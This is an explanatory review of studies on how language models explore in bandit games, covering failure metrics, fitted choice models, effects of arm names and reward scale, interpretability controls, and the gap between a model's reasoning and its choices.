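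A greedy player could produce the same pattern. Suppose one arm pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the player has seen one random result from each. It picks the arm with the higher average and tosses a coin if they are equal. Across many trials, it picks the worse arm 40% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. With 100 random results from each arm, it picks the worse arm in about 0.2% of trials, and the entropy is close to 0. Yet unless the averages tie, the player's history fully determines its choice. The entropy comes from differences between histories, and it falls because averages vary less in larger samples.

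Rentschler and Roberts say the mechanism is not theoretically established. Their main measure of exploration, total reward, cannot establish it either, because an agent can also earn more by making better use of its results. They also filled the transformer's context with random play before each test, so it did not start with an empty history. A stronger test would fix each arm's number of pulls and average reward and change only irrelevant details, such as the order of the rounds. If the transformer uses pseudo-Thompson sampling, its choice should still vary, but less when the same averages come from more pulls.

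None of these studies has reverse-engineered the circuit that a transformer trained on bandit histories uses to pick an arm. Lin and colleagues leave the question of which algorithm their trained models use to future work. Liang and Lai come closest. They found the predicted structure in trained weights, but their network computes SARSA updates, and another rule chooses the action. Bloom traced a circuit through to an action, but the model had no history to learn from.

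## How language models behave on bandits

Small transformers can learn to explore from training on bandit histories. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models, which learn mainly to predict text, also explore without extra training. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all from 2023. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the test. For example, *DORA Explorer* (2026) adopts the same set-up as a minimal "unit test" for new exploration methods.

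### The 2024 test

The main game has five arms. The best one gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls and the other four on 40%. The prompt describes the arms as buttons and states how many rounds the game lasts. After each answer, a program draws the reward and adds it to the history in the next prompt. An easier version has four arms, with reward rates of 75% for the best arm and 25% for the others.

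Krishnamurthy and colleagues built the 32 prompts from five two-way choices. The prompt describes the arms as buttons or advertisements and gives the history as a raw list or a summary of each arm. It may also hint at the need to balance exploration and exploitation, and it may let the model reason in writing before answering. The model either names one arm or gives each arm a probability, which the program uses to draw one at random. Each change could remove a different obstacle. For example, a summary helps a model that makes mistakes with averages, while stating probabilities helps a model that can choose good probabilities but can't draw from them at random.

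Each round takes a separate query, which makes these games expensive. GPT-3.5 played 20 games of 100 rounds for each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, which took about 200,000 queries in total. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much to run, so it played only ten games for each of ten combinations, plus a few longer sets of 200 or 500 rounds.

### Two failures that reward can hide

In most of the failed combinations, the model stopped choosing the best arm early in some games and never came back to it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure and measure it as follows:

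SuffFailFreq(t) = share of games in which the model never picks the best arm from round t to the end

They usually set t to the halfway point. An agent that has stopped pulling the best arm can't learn that this arm is the best, so a longer game is unlikely to help.

The less common problem was a uniform-like failure, in which the model keeps choosing all the arms about equally often and makes no use of what it has learned. The measure for this is

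K · MinFrac = K × (pulls of the least-pulled arm) / (total pulls), averaged over games

where K is the number of arms. It is 1 if every arm gets the same number of pulls and 0 if some arm gets none. In a good player it falls as the game goes on.

The test needs both measures because each misses a failure that the other detects. A player that picks among five arms at random almost never has a suffix failure, since its chance of going 50 rounds without choosing the best arm is about 1 in 70,000. A player stuck on a single arm has a K · MinFrac near zero, which on its own looks like very efficient play.

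The table gives results for 100-round games. The basic prompt presents the arms as buttons and gives a raw list of past results, with no hint and no written reasoning. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the expected result of always playing a worse arm and 1 is the expected result of always playing the best arm. The last column gives the share of rounds in which the player chose the arm with the highest average reward so far.

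| Player | Median reward | Suffix failures | K · MinFrac | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, states probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
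| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt has the highest reward in the table, yet in half of its games it never picked the best arm in the last 50 rounds. In some games it settled on the best arm almost at once, and in the others it hardly ever tried it. A player that settles on the best arm in half of its games and on a worse arm in the rest averages a reward of 0.5, however long the games are. A player that explores starts with a lower average that rises towards 1, but 100 rounds are too few for it to gain a clear lead. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 games and earned far less than UCB and Thompson sampling.

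Luck makes the comparison even less precise. Even if a player always picks the best arm, its average payout over 100 rounds varies by about 0.05 either way. Good and bad arms differ by only 0.2, so this variation shifts the score of a single game by about a quarter of the whole scale.

Average reward can also hide a uniform-like failure, because every agent that explores makes some bad pulls early on. GPT-4 scored 0.33 when it stated probabilities, not much less than greedy's 0.40, although the two played in opposite ways. GPT-4 still gave its least-used arm about 8 of the 100 pulls. Over 200 rounds this share did not fall, and the lost reward became clear.

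### What the summary changed

Only the combination in the last row of the table avoided both failures. Its prompt also had to end with a reminder to reason in writing, because GPT-4 didn't reliably do so otherwise. Without the reminder, GPT-4 had suffix failures in three of ten games. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed with every prompt.

The summary alone did not make GPT-4 explore. With the raw list, GPT-4 chose the arm with the highest average in 52% of rounds. With a summary that stated the averages, it did so in 99% of rounds and got stuck slightly more often. The summary seems to have replaced confused choices with greedy ones. GPT-4 explored successfully only when the prompt also contained the hint and the firm request to reason. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that the changes interact, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

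The 52% figure also shows why non-greedy choices are a poor sign of exploration. GPT-4 with the basic prompt passed over the leading arm in almost half of all rounds, more often than UCB or Thompson sampling did. But in those rounds it stayed with whichever arm it had committed to instead of testing arms it had rarely tried.

Ten games are too few to show that a prompt succeeds, because a player that fails in a quarter of its games still has about a 6% chance of getting through ten without a failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran 40 games of 200 rounds with the successful prompt, and 40 more with the raw list in place of the summary. The summary version had a suffix failure in one game and the raw version in five. If both versions were equally likely to fail, the six failures would split at least this far in the summary's favour about one time in ten. The raw version also had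 the higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54. The comparison therefore supports the summary less strongly than the paper's conclusions suggest.

Work by Chanwoo Park and colleagues, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues discuss, provides better support. On the same five-armed game, GPT-4 and GPT-4o avoided both failures when the prompt divided each result by the model's probability of choosing that arm, but failed without this step. So two different ways of preparing the history seem to help.

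On the easier game, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most prompts and mostly played greedily. With rates of 75% and 25%, the first few pulls are usually enough to identify the best arm, so a little exploration is enough. Success on an easy bandit is therefore weak evidence that a model explores. A similarly wide gap probably explains why GPT-4 played well in another 2024 study, where the two arms were 0.6 apart.

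### Testing exploitation and exploration separately

A model can fail a full game because it doesn't try uncertain arms or because it can't tell which arm looks best. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested for these problems separately. In their exploitation test, the model sees a finished history with the same number of results from each of five arms and has to name the arm with the highest average. This requires no exploration, and the equal counts remove the usual link between an arm's value and how often it appears.

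GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history grew longer and as the top two averages came closer together. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model (one trained to write out its thinking before it answers), got every puzzle right. Harris and Slivkins say the older models' mistakes partly explain the 2024 failures. Those mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because when GPT-4 had a summary, it found the leading arm almost every time but still got stuck.

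Exploitation is harder in a contextual bandit, where the best arm depends on information that changes from round to round. In the simplest version, two numbers on a screen affect the payoffs of two buttons. GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression, a basic statistical method that suits this puzzle exactly, sets an upper limit on their performance. When GPT-4 could run Python code, it did better than the larger GPT-5.2. That experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code.

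Harris and Slivkins also designed a puzzle in which the contexts were objects in a room, the actions were things like eating the food or leaving, and the payoffs were nonlinear. Linear regression, which fits such payoffs poorly, chose the best action only 70% of the time, and every configuration of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse. So newer models can use the record of past rewards in a plain bandit, but this skill doesn't extend to every decision based on past rewards.

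In the exploration tests, models suggested a few promising options from a very large set. In one task, a model picked ten films from a catalogue of 1,682, and the bandit algorithm UCB1 then chose among those ten for 1,000 rounds. The rewards came from a real user's ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. The total reward was about 735 with Mistral-7B's picks, 672 with Qwen-2.5's and 570 with random films.

This ability is useful but differs from directed exploration. The model generates its suggestions before it receives any rewards, and it can draw on prior information about films. UCB1 then tracks the uncertainty and selects which film to try next.

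### How to fit a choice model

Failure rates show whether a player explores enough, but they don't separate directed exploration from noise. Tomov and colleagues separated the two in people by fitting a formula to their choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, using two games with existing data from human players.

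The first game, which 45 people had played online, has two arms with fixed average rewards and lasts ten rounds. The second, which 31 people had played in a laboratory, has four arms and lasts 300 rounds. Its arms' average rewards drift during the game, so a player has to keep checking arms that used to be bad. The language models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with and without an instruction to think out loud. They also included the reasoning models o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different amounts of built-in thinking.

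The formula has two parts. The first describes how the player learns. For each arm it keeps an estimated mean Q and an uncertainty S, which is the standard deviation of that estimate. After a reward r from an arm, it updates them:

κ = S² / (S² + σ²)
Q ← Q + κ · (r − Q)
S² ← (1 − κ) · S²

Here σ² is the variance of the rewards, and κ determines how much a single reward counts, which is a lot when the player knows little. In the two-armed game, if σ² = 10 and a player starts with Q = 0 and S = 10, a first reward of 8 raises Q to 7.3 and reduces S to 3.0. When the arms drift, a further step makes S grow again for arms that the player is not choosing.

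The second part turns these estimates into choice probabilities:

P(choose arm k) is proportional to exp(β · [Q_k + φ · S_k + ρ · last_k])

The term last_k is 1 if arm k was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A low β makes choices more random. A positive φ gives uncertain arms a bonus, as UCB does, so φ measures directed exploration. A positive ρ means that the player tends to repeat its last choice.

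To fit the formula, a researcher guesses values for β, φ and ρ, then uses the player's real history to compute the probability of each choice the player made. The product of these probabilities measures how well the values fit the whole game, and the researcher searches for the values that maximize it. Zhang and colleagues used a Bayesian version that also estimates how the values vary within each group of players. They compared several formulas by how well each predicted the choices of players left out of the fit, and the best formula differed between language models.

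### What the fits found

In the two-armed game, language models that answered without thinking chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. Thinking out loud made their choices less random and raised φ. Directed exploration rose close to the human level in Gemini 2.0 Flash and above it in DeepSeek-V3, but stayed below it in GPT-4o-mini. With a high level of built-in thinking, o3-mini also showed more directed exploration than people.

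These differences hardly affected the results. The arms' averages are usually so far apart that one pull of each identifies the better arm about 90% of the time. People, language models and standard algorithms all took the leading arm in 84% to 96% of rounds, and their regret differed by roughly one bad choice. Zhang and colleagues later extended the game to 300 rounds, and the models with the most advanced reasoning came close to UCB's regret, though the task demands little exploration.

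The drifting game was harder. Thinking out loud raised φ for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but φ stayed negative, so the models still tended to avoid uncertain arms. More built-in thinking also raised φ in the reasoning models but didn't produce effective directed exploration. People had the lowest regret.

Thinking still cut the models' regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms. They could have done so without seeking information, by choosing less randomly or tracking the changing average payoffs more closely. The standard algorithms are also weak baselines here because they are designed for fixed payoffs.

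Sampling temperature doesn't explain the randomness in the fits. Zhang and colleagues varied it for the models without built-in thinking and found no systematic change in β, φ or ρ.

### Early commitment in newer models

Some newer models still commit to an arm very early. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 a choice between two equally good arms. The models almost always began with the arm called X. With strict sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched arms after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. This behavior can't be detected from reward scores, because choosing either of two equal arms causes no regret.

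When one arm was clearly better, the same models picked it 95% to 98% of the time and rarely checked the other one. Excellent play would produce this result, but so would a habit of staying with an early winner. Forcing more variety with a temperature of 2 didn't help. Gemini-2.5 picked the better arm only 65% of the time at that setting, because the extra randomness didn't target uncertain options.

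The habit does more harm when the first impression is wrong. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent assigns each of 50 tasks to one of two other agents, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, UCB moved towards the better agent while still trying the other. The language models usually settled on one agent within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. GPT-4's games in 2024 split the same way, with some settling on the better option and others on a worse one.

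Reasoning seems to help models interpret evidence more than it helps them decide what evidence to collect. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates the two and reports that reasoning greatly improves inference but only modestly improves the choice of what to sample. GPT-5-mini's perfect score on the exploitation puzzles fits this pattern, since a model can be very good at finding the leading arm and still not check the others. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) also found that giving the arms informative names makes models explore less.

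### Different strategies, the same choices

A fitted φ summarises a pattern in the choices, and different processes can produce the same pattern. In a two-armed game, suppose that arm A has an estimated mean of 7 after four pulls, arm B has 5 after one pull, and the most recent pull was B. Under the learning rule above, the uncertainties are about 1.6 for A and 3.0 for B. Three players could use the following settings:

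| Player | Settings | Chance of B | If B has four pulls | If the last pull was A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | β = 0.4, φ = 0, ρ = 0 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Uncertainty-seeking | β = 1, φ = 0.83, ρ = 0 | 31% | 12% | 31% |
| Repeating | β = 1, φ = 0, ρ = 1.2 | 31% | 31% | 4% |

All three players pick B with the same probability, but only the second explores in a directed way. Each of the last two columns changes one fact about the history and keeps the estimated means fixed, which makes it possible to tell the players apart. In ordinary play these facts change together, because each pull makes an arm both the most recent choice and less uncertain. A habit of returning to familiar arms can therefore look like a dislike of uncertainty. The formula's ρ covers only the previous round, so a model with a longer-lasting preference for a few arms might get a negative φ in the drifting game even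 if it doesn't represent uncertainty.

The reverse mistake is also possible. A player that tries every arm three times and then stays with the best will often pick arms with few pulls early on. A fit could give this player a positive φ, even though it only tracks whether each arm has been pulled three times.

Zhang and colleagues tested their formula on algorithms whose workings they knew. UCB received a large φ, as expected. But when they increased UCB's bonus, the fitted β fell, as if the algorithm had become noisier, although UCB doesn't choose at random. The fit also gave UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy a tendency to repeat choices. None of them has this tendency built in; they repeat an arm because it keeps looking best. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the fitted values as a description of behaviour and do not claim that a language model works like the formula.

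A second formula in the same paper leads to a different conclusion about o3-mini. It adds random noise to each arm's average reward and divides the noise by (pulls + 1)^α. The best long-run trade-off is at α = 0.5, and at higher values exploration stops too soon. The estimate for o3-mini was above 0.5, so the paper classes it as an under-explorer that fails to explore in a directed way. Yet in the ten-round game, estimates from the first formula showed more directed exploration in o3-mini than in people. One possible reason is that the second formula has no separate bonus for uncertain arms. It can describe exploration only as noise, so a player that tries uncertain arms predictably may seem to explore very little.

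Researchers usually check a fitting method by simulating players with known settings and trying to recover those settings. Zhang and colleagues did this for 100 simulated players in the drifting game and recovered the group averages of β, φ and ρ to within about 2%. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) also reports that choices in a simple visual task identified the correct model as long as the noise added after the decision was low or moderate. These tests show that the method works when the true strategy is among the candidates, but a language model's strategy may not be among them.

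A model's single choices don't reliably show whether it will explore well over a full game. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds, like those they had given UCB, and recorded how often it picked the leading arm and the least-tried arm. One prompt made it look too greedy and another too uniform. With two other prompts, its choices fell within the range of UCB and Thompson sampling, although both prompts had failed in full games.

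Histories composed by hand can rule out some explanations, as in the table of three players, and access to the model's activations allows another kind of test. Unlike the noisy and repeating players, the uncertainty-seeking player needs some internal quantity that falls as B's record grows, and changing that quantity should change its choice. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* takes a first step towards such a test, though its evidence is so far only correlational. It fits a behavioural model to choices, uses the fit to predict how the hidden quantities behind each decision should change, and finds that the geometry of the residual stream in an open-weight reasoning model follows these predictions.

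## How wording and reward scale change the choice

A language model playing a bandit is given names for the arms, in some order, and rewards as numbers that may look large or small. UCB1 makes the same choices whatever the arms are called, but a language model has learned from text in which "excellent" things usually turn out better than "awful" ones. Changing only the names can move a model from perfect play to the worst possible play, so a bandit described in words doesn't test decision-making separately from language.

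### Names that agree or conflict with the rewards

Austin and colleagues designed their "semantic bandit" to measure this effect. It has three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and a game lasts ten turns. Rewards follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around each average, with a standard deviation of 12.5, 6.25 or 0. The main results come from the version with a standard deviation of 0, where pulling each arm once reveals all three rewards.

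The same game comes in three scenarios: a plain bandit, a farmer choosing a field, and a website recommending clothes. The arms have one of four kinds of name:

- random strings such as "f4tjo5", as a neutral control
- ranks, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward"
- adjectives such as "fabulous", "typical" and "awful"
- names that call on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", or a tank top and a heavy parka for a customer in a known climate

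In the helpful version, the most attractive name belongs to the best arm. In the misleading version, the best and worst arms swap names.

Austin and colleagues ran ten games per condition with OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and shuffled the order of the arms before each game. The table gives regret in the clothing scenario, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

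| Names of the arms | OLMo | Qwen3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Adjectives, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Garments, helpful | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Garments, misleading | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

UCB1 scores 0.15 in every row because it tries each arm once. Trying the two worse arms loses 25 and 50 points, out of the 500 that a player could lose in ten turns. To score much lower, a player has to skip at least one arm, which is safe only if the name already shows which arm is best.

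OLMo never tried a second arm in either of the games with ranks, so it got a perfect score when the ranks were helpful and the worst possible score when they were misleading. Qwen3 tried all three arms in every game with random strings, but only 1.2 on average with helpful ranks and 1.3 with misleading ones. With random strings, OLMo tried an average of 2.5 arms when the prompt described a bandit, but only 1.2 when it described clothes.

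Gemini mostly played like UCB1, but it could reason at any length, while the other two models were limited to 150 tokens. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of longer reasoning. Gemini also did worse when Austin and colleagues added two more arms. In the plain bandit with misleading ranks, its regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60.

With ten games per condition, a single game spent on the worst arm shifts the average by 0.1, so the small differences in the table mean little. Austin and colleagues say that firm statistical claims need more runs. But the gap between 0.01 and 0.90 is too large to come from a few unusual games.

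Warning the model in the prompt that names may mislead helped somewhat. In the plain bandit with misleading ranks, the warning cut Qwen3's regret from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding "Make sure to explore" cut it to about 0.25. The same additions raised regret from 0 to 0.17 when the ranks were helpful. Telling the model to explore also removes the decision that the experiment is supposed to test.

One of Gemini's games shows how an arm's name can lead to a choice that looks like directed exploration. The customer was in a cold climate, and the best arm was the tank top. By turn 7, Gemini had pulled a t-shirt five times for an average of 50 and a flannel shirt twice for an average of 25, but had never tried the tank top. It then chose the flannel shirt again. Because the flannel shirt had a lower average and fewer pulls than the t-shirt, a fitted choice model could attribute this choice to an uncertainty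 bonus. But UCB1 would have chosen the tank top. Gemini's written reasoning mentioned both the small number of flannel trials and the cold, and it rejected the tank top as unsuitable for the weather.

### Do models expect rewards on a particular scale?

Austin and colleagues also ran the game with 100 subtracted from every reward, which made the average rewards −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stayed the same, but the models explored much more. With misleading ranks, Qwen3's regret fell from 0.71–0.90 to 0.15–0.20, depending on the scenario. In the farm scenario with random strings, OLMo tried 2.8 arms instead of 1.4.

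To find the reward at which the models' behavior changes, one experiment forced the first choice to be the arm with the attractive name and recorded whether the model then switched. The reward for that first choice ranged from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with 20 repetitions at each value. Qwen3 and OLMo switched far more often when the reward was below zero. In Gemini, this effect appeared only with garment names in the clothing scenario.

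Austin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have a prior about the scale of rewards, learned from their training text. The evidence is good for a threshold at zero but weak for a more specific scale. Between −2 and 2, reward size had no consistent effect, and a possible second threshold near 1 did not appear in every model and scenario. Size did matter over a wider range. In the clothing scenario with misleading ranks, dividing the positive rewards by 100 lowered Qwen3's regret from 0.90 to 0.35.

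A greedy player can also explore more after negative rewards, without taking uncertainty into account. Suppose it assumes that any arm it hasn't tried will give 0. If the rewards are −25, −50 and −75, every arm gives less than 0, so it tries all three and then settles on the best, with a regret of 0.15. If the rewards are 75, 50 and 25, it never leaves its first arm. With random names, that arm is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst, so the average regret is 0.50. OLMo comes close to this in the farm scenario, with a regret of 0.14 for negative rewards and 0.47 for positive ones. Qwen3 doesn't fit this pattern, since with random strings it tried every arm even when the rewards were positive.

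This greedy player isn't necessarily making a mistake either. The prompts described each arm's average as "fixed but unknown" and gave no range, so a player has to rely on its own expectation about untried arms. If it expects values around zero, a first reward of −25 is a good reason to try another arm. Before calling the effect a bias, a researcher would have to state the range in the prompt and check that the effect remains.

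### Values learned relative to a partner

A model can also judge a reward relative to the rewards shown next to it. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested for this with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payouts in the pairs were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose five times within each pair and saw both machines' payouts every time. It then chose within all 28 possible pairs without further feedback, with the full record still in the prompt.

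This design rules out several other explanations. Every machine has the same number of results, so neither uncertainty nor the frequency of a name can explain a preference. The model sees both payouts whichever machine it picks, so it doesn't need to explore. The prompt leaves out the model's earlier choices, so the model can't repeat them.

By the end of the learning phase, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better machine of a pair 99% of the time. But when it had to choose between an $18 machine that had been the better one in its pair and a $21 machine that had been the worse one in another pair, it picked the $21 machine in only 17% of runs. When the difference was larger, $33 against $18, it picked the $33 machine 90% of the time.

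Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, describe such choices with a formula that mixes two values:

v = (1 − ω) · absolute value + ω · relative value

The absolute value places a payout on a scale from 0 to 1 over all payouts so far. The relative value does the same using only the payouts in that round, so with two machines the higher payout gets 1 and the lower gets 0. The weight ω sets the mix. If every machine paid exactly its average, the full range would be $15 to $36, and ω = 0.2 would give these values:

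| Machine | Partner | Absolute value | Relative value | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $15 | 3/21 = 0.14 | 1 | 0.31 |
| $21 | $24 | 6/21 = 0.29 | 0 | 0.23 |
| $33 | $36 | 18/21 = 0.86 | 0 | 0.69 |

A player that uses v wrongly prefers $18 to $21 but correctly prefers $33 to $18, as GPT-4 Turbo usually did. The mistake occurs whenever ω is above 1/8. But relative value makes the better machine easier to pick within the original pairs, because it widens the gap between $18 and $15 from 0.14 to 0.31.

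Small changes in wording had large effects on GPT-4 Turbo, even though the payout distributions stayed the same. When each line of the record also stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other, the model picked $21 over $18 in 3% of runs. It did so in 97% of runs when the prompt asked it to estimate each machine's payout before choosing, and in 87% when the record listed each payout on its own line without numbering the rounds.

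The larger study covered five tasks and four models, with 30 runs for each combination of task, model and prompt. Adding explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the final test from 77% to 73%. The bias was significant in four tasks with the comparisons and in two without them. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

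### What an activation difference might reflect

Hayes and colleagues also recorded the final hidden layer of Gemma-7b, a small open model without chat training, just before it named a machine, across 2,800 choices. For each of the layer's 3,072 units, they fitted a regression that predicted the unit's activation from the differences in absolute and relative value between the two machines on offer.

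| Prompt | Units that track absolute value | Units that track relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 3% |
| With comparisons | 2% | 72% |

A researcher who used only the second prompt might conclude that the model represents value relative to a partner. The first prompt supports nearly the opposite conclusion, even though the weights and the task are the same.

The regressions also don't establish that the units represent value at all. With the comparisons, Gemma-7b picked the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time, and the regression did not include the choice, so a unit that tracked the upcoming choice would seem to track relative value. A unit that responds to comparison words near a machine's name might also seem to track it.

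Steering vectors have the same problem. Suppose a researcher makes an exploration vector by comparing games where Qwen3 switches with games where it repeats its choice. Rewards of 75 and −25 would make the two behaviours clearly different, but all the prompts in one group would contain minus signs, so the vector would include the model's response to negative numbers. Adding it to a new game might make the model switch by making good results resemble losses, without affecting any estimate of uncertainty.

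The arms' names and their order in the list can get into a vector in the same way. If the uncertain arm is usually named "Arid Desert", the vector may contain something about poor soil. If that arm is usually listed second, the vector may contain "second".

### Controls for wording, scale and position

Researchers can address this by changing each of these features while keeping the bandit the same, and checking whether the internal signal still tracks the arm's value or uncertainty.

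| Control | How to apply it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | Use random strings | The signal reflects the meaning of a name |
| Permuted names | Give every name to every arm equally often | The signal reflects a preference for certain names |
| Shifted rewards | Add the same number to every reward | The signal reflects the sign of the reward |
| Rescaled rewards | Multiply every reward by the same number | The signal reflects the size of the numbers |
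| Swapped order | Present each history with the arms in both orders | The signal reflects position |
| New wording | Find the signal in one scenario and test it in another | The signal reflects the scenario |

Permuting the names, unlike using neutral ones, also measures how strongly names affect the choice. For example, a model's logit for the better arm might be 3 higher than for the worse arm when the names are helpful, and 1 lower when they are misleading. If the two influences add up, the rewards contribute 1 (the average of 3 and −1) and the names contribute 2. But they may not add up. Austin and colleagues found that names had less influence when rewards were negative, so the comparison needs to be repeated on each reward scale.

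Multiplying rewards is an established test for ordinary learning algorithms, and *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses factors from 0.01 to 100. In a bandit, though, multiplying rewards can also change the correct choice. UCB1 picks arm B in the earlier example, but if every reward is 100 times larger and the bonus stays the same, A scores 60.63 and B scores 41.09, so UCB1 switches to A. The bonus has to grow by the same factor to keep the choice at B, and a language model can only make the equivalent adjustment if it knows the reward range. Adding a constant is a cleaner test because it changes both scores by the same amount.

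Position may also explain why the models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* nearly always started with X, since the instructions always named planet X before planet Y. The design can't separate a preference for the first option named from a preference for the letter X. X was also the better arm in every game with unequal arms, so starting there made the models' high success rates easier to reach.

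Hayes and colleagues randomised the order of the machines on every trial and measured the preference for the one listed first. Their fitted models add an average of 1.18 to that machine's score, so the first of two equally good machines has a 76% chance of being chosen. Randomising the order stops this from favouring one machine on average, but the preference still affects the response to each prompt. When studying activations, it is better to run the same history in both orders and compare the activations.

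This control may matter less for newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position hardly affects performance when models produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. The bias is generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. The control is therefore especially important in interpretability experiments, which often use small open models and short answers.

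The last control in the table, new wording, is the broadest. A direction for uncertainty found in the farm scenario should also predict uncertainty in the clothes scenario, and a steering vector made from button prompts should also work on slot machine prompts. But if both scenarios list the uncertain arm second, a direction that works in both could still be tracking the arm's position instead of its uncertainty, so the new wording has to be combined with the other controls.

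### When a name is worth trusting

Choosing an arm by its name can be sensible. If "Highest Reward" is the best arm, trying the others wastes pulls, and helpful names allowed OLMo and Qwen3 to beat UCB1. In a ten-turn game, a player that always follows the names has a regret of 0 if they are helpful and 1 if they are misleading, while a player that tries every arm once has a regret of 0.15. Following the names is therefore better if they are right more than 85% of the time. In a 100-turn game, trying every arm once has a regret of only 0.015, so the names would have to be right more than 98.5% of the time.

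*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such knowledge on simulated film recommendations. When the reward depended on features of the text, the best language-model method had an average regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. This method asks a model several times to predict the rewards of all the films, then uses a UCB-style formula to pick the film with the highest average prediction plus a bonus for the spread of the predictions. A model that chose films directly did no better than LinUCB, with an average regret of 11.5.

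When the reward was a simple function of numbers, LinUCB had a regret of 36.6, compared with 190 for the model that chose directly. In tests of sorting customer complaints and questions into categories, standard bandit algorithms that used numerical representations of the text often matched or beat the language models.

An internal signal that responds to an arm's name may therefore be part of a reasonable value estimate. One way to combine the two sources is to treat the name as if it were worth k earlier pulls:

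estimate = (k · reward suggested by the name + n · average reward) / (k + n)

where n is the number of real pulls. In Gemini's game, suppose "flannel" in a cold climate suggests a reward of 75 and the name is worth two pulls. After two rewards of 25, the estimate is 50, the same as the t-shirt's average, so going back to the flannel shirt would be reasonable for a player that expects noisy rewards. After ten rewards of 25, the estimate is 33, and the name should no longer decide the choice.

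Researchers can distinguish useful prior knowledge from a fixed preference by keeping the arms' names and average rewards the same and increasing only the number of pulls. If the name serves as prior knowledge, its effect on the internal signal and on the choice should shrink as the number of pulls grows. If the effect is just as large after 50 pulls, the rewards aren't correcting the model's preference for the name.

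## When a model's reasoning and its choices disagree

Many language models write out their reasoning before they name an arm, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the choice. Sometimes a model works out which arm a rule favours and then picks a different one, a failure that researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

### Scoring the reasoning and the choice separately

In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between reasoning and choices in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt told the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute a score for every button and choose according to the scores. The model played 64 games of 50 rounds each, with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning per round.

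A program then extracted the scores from the reasoning and compared them with the true scores. The reasoning counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the right arm, even if its numbers were slightly off. The choice counted as optimal if the model picked the arm with the highest UCB score, and as greedy if it picked the arm with the highest score among those it had already tried. The table gives the share of all decisions in each group.

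| | Optimal choice | Greedy choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

By these figures, the model's reasoning was correct in about 90% of decisions (the paper's text gives 87% in one place and 89% in another). When the reasoning was correct, the model made the optimal choice only 24% of the time and the greedy choice 64% of the time.

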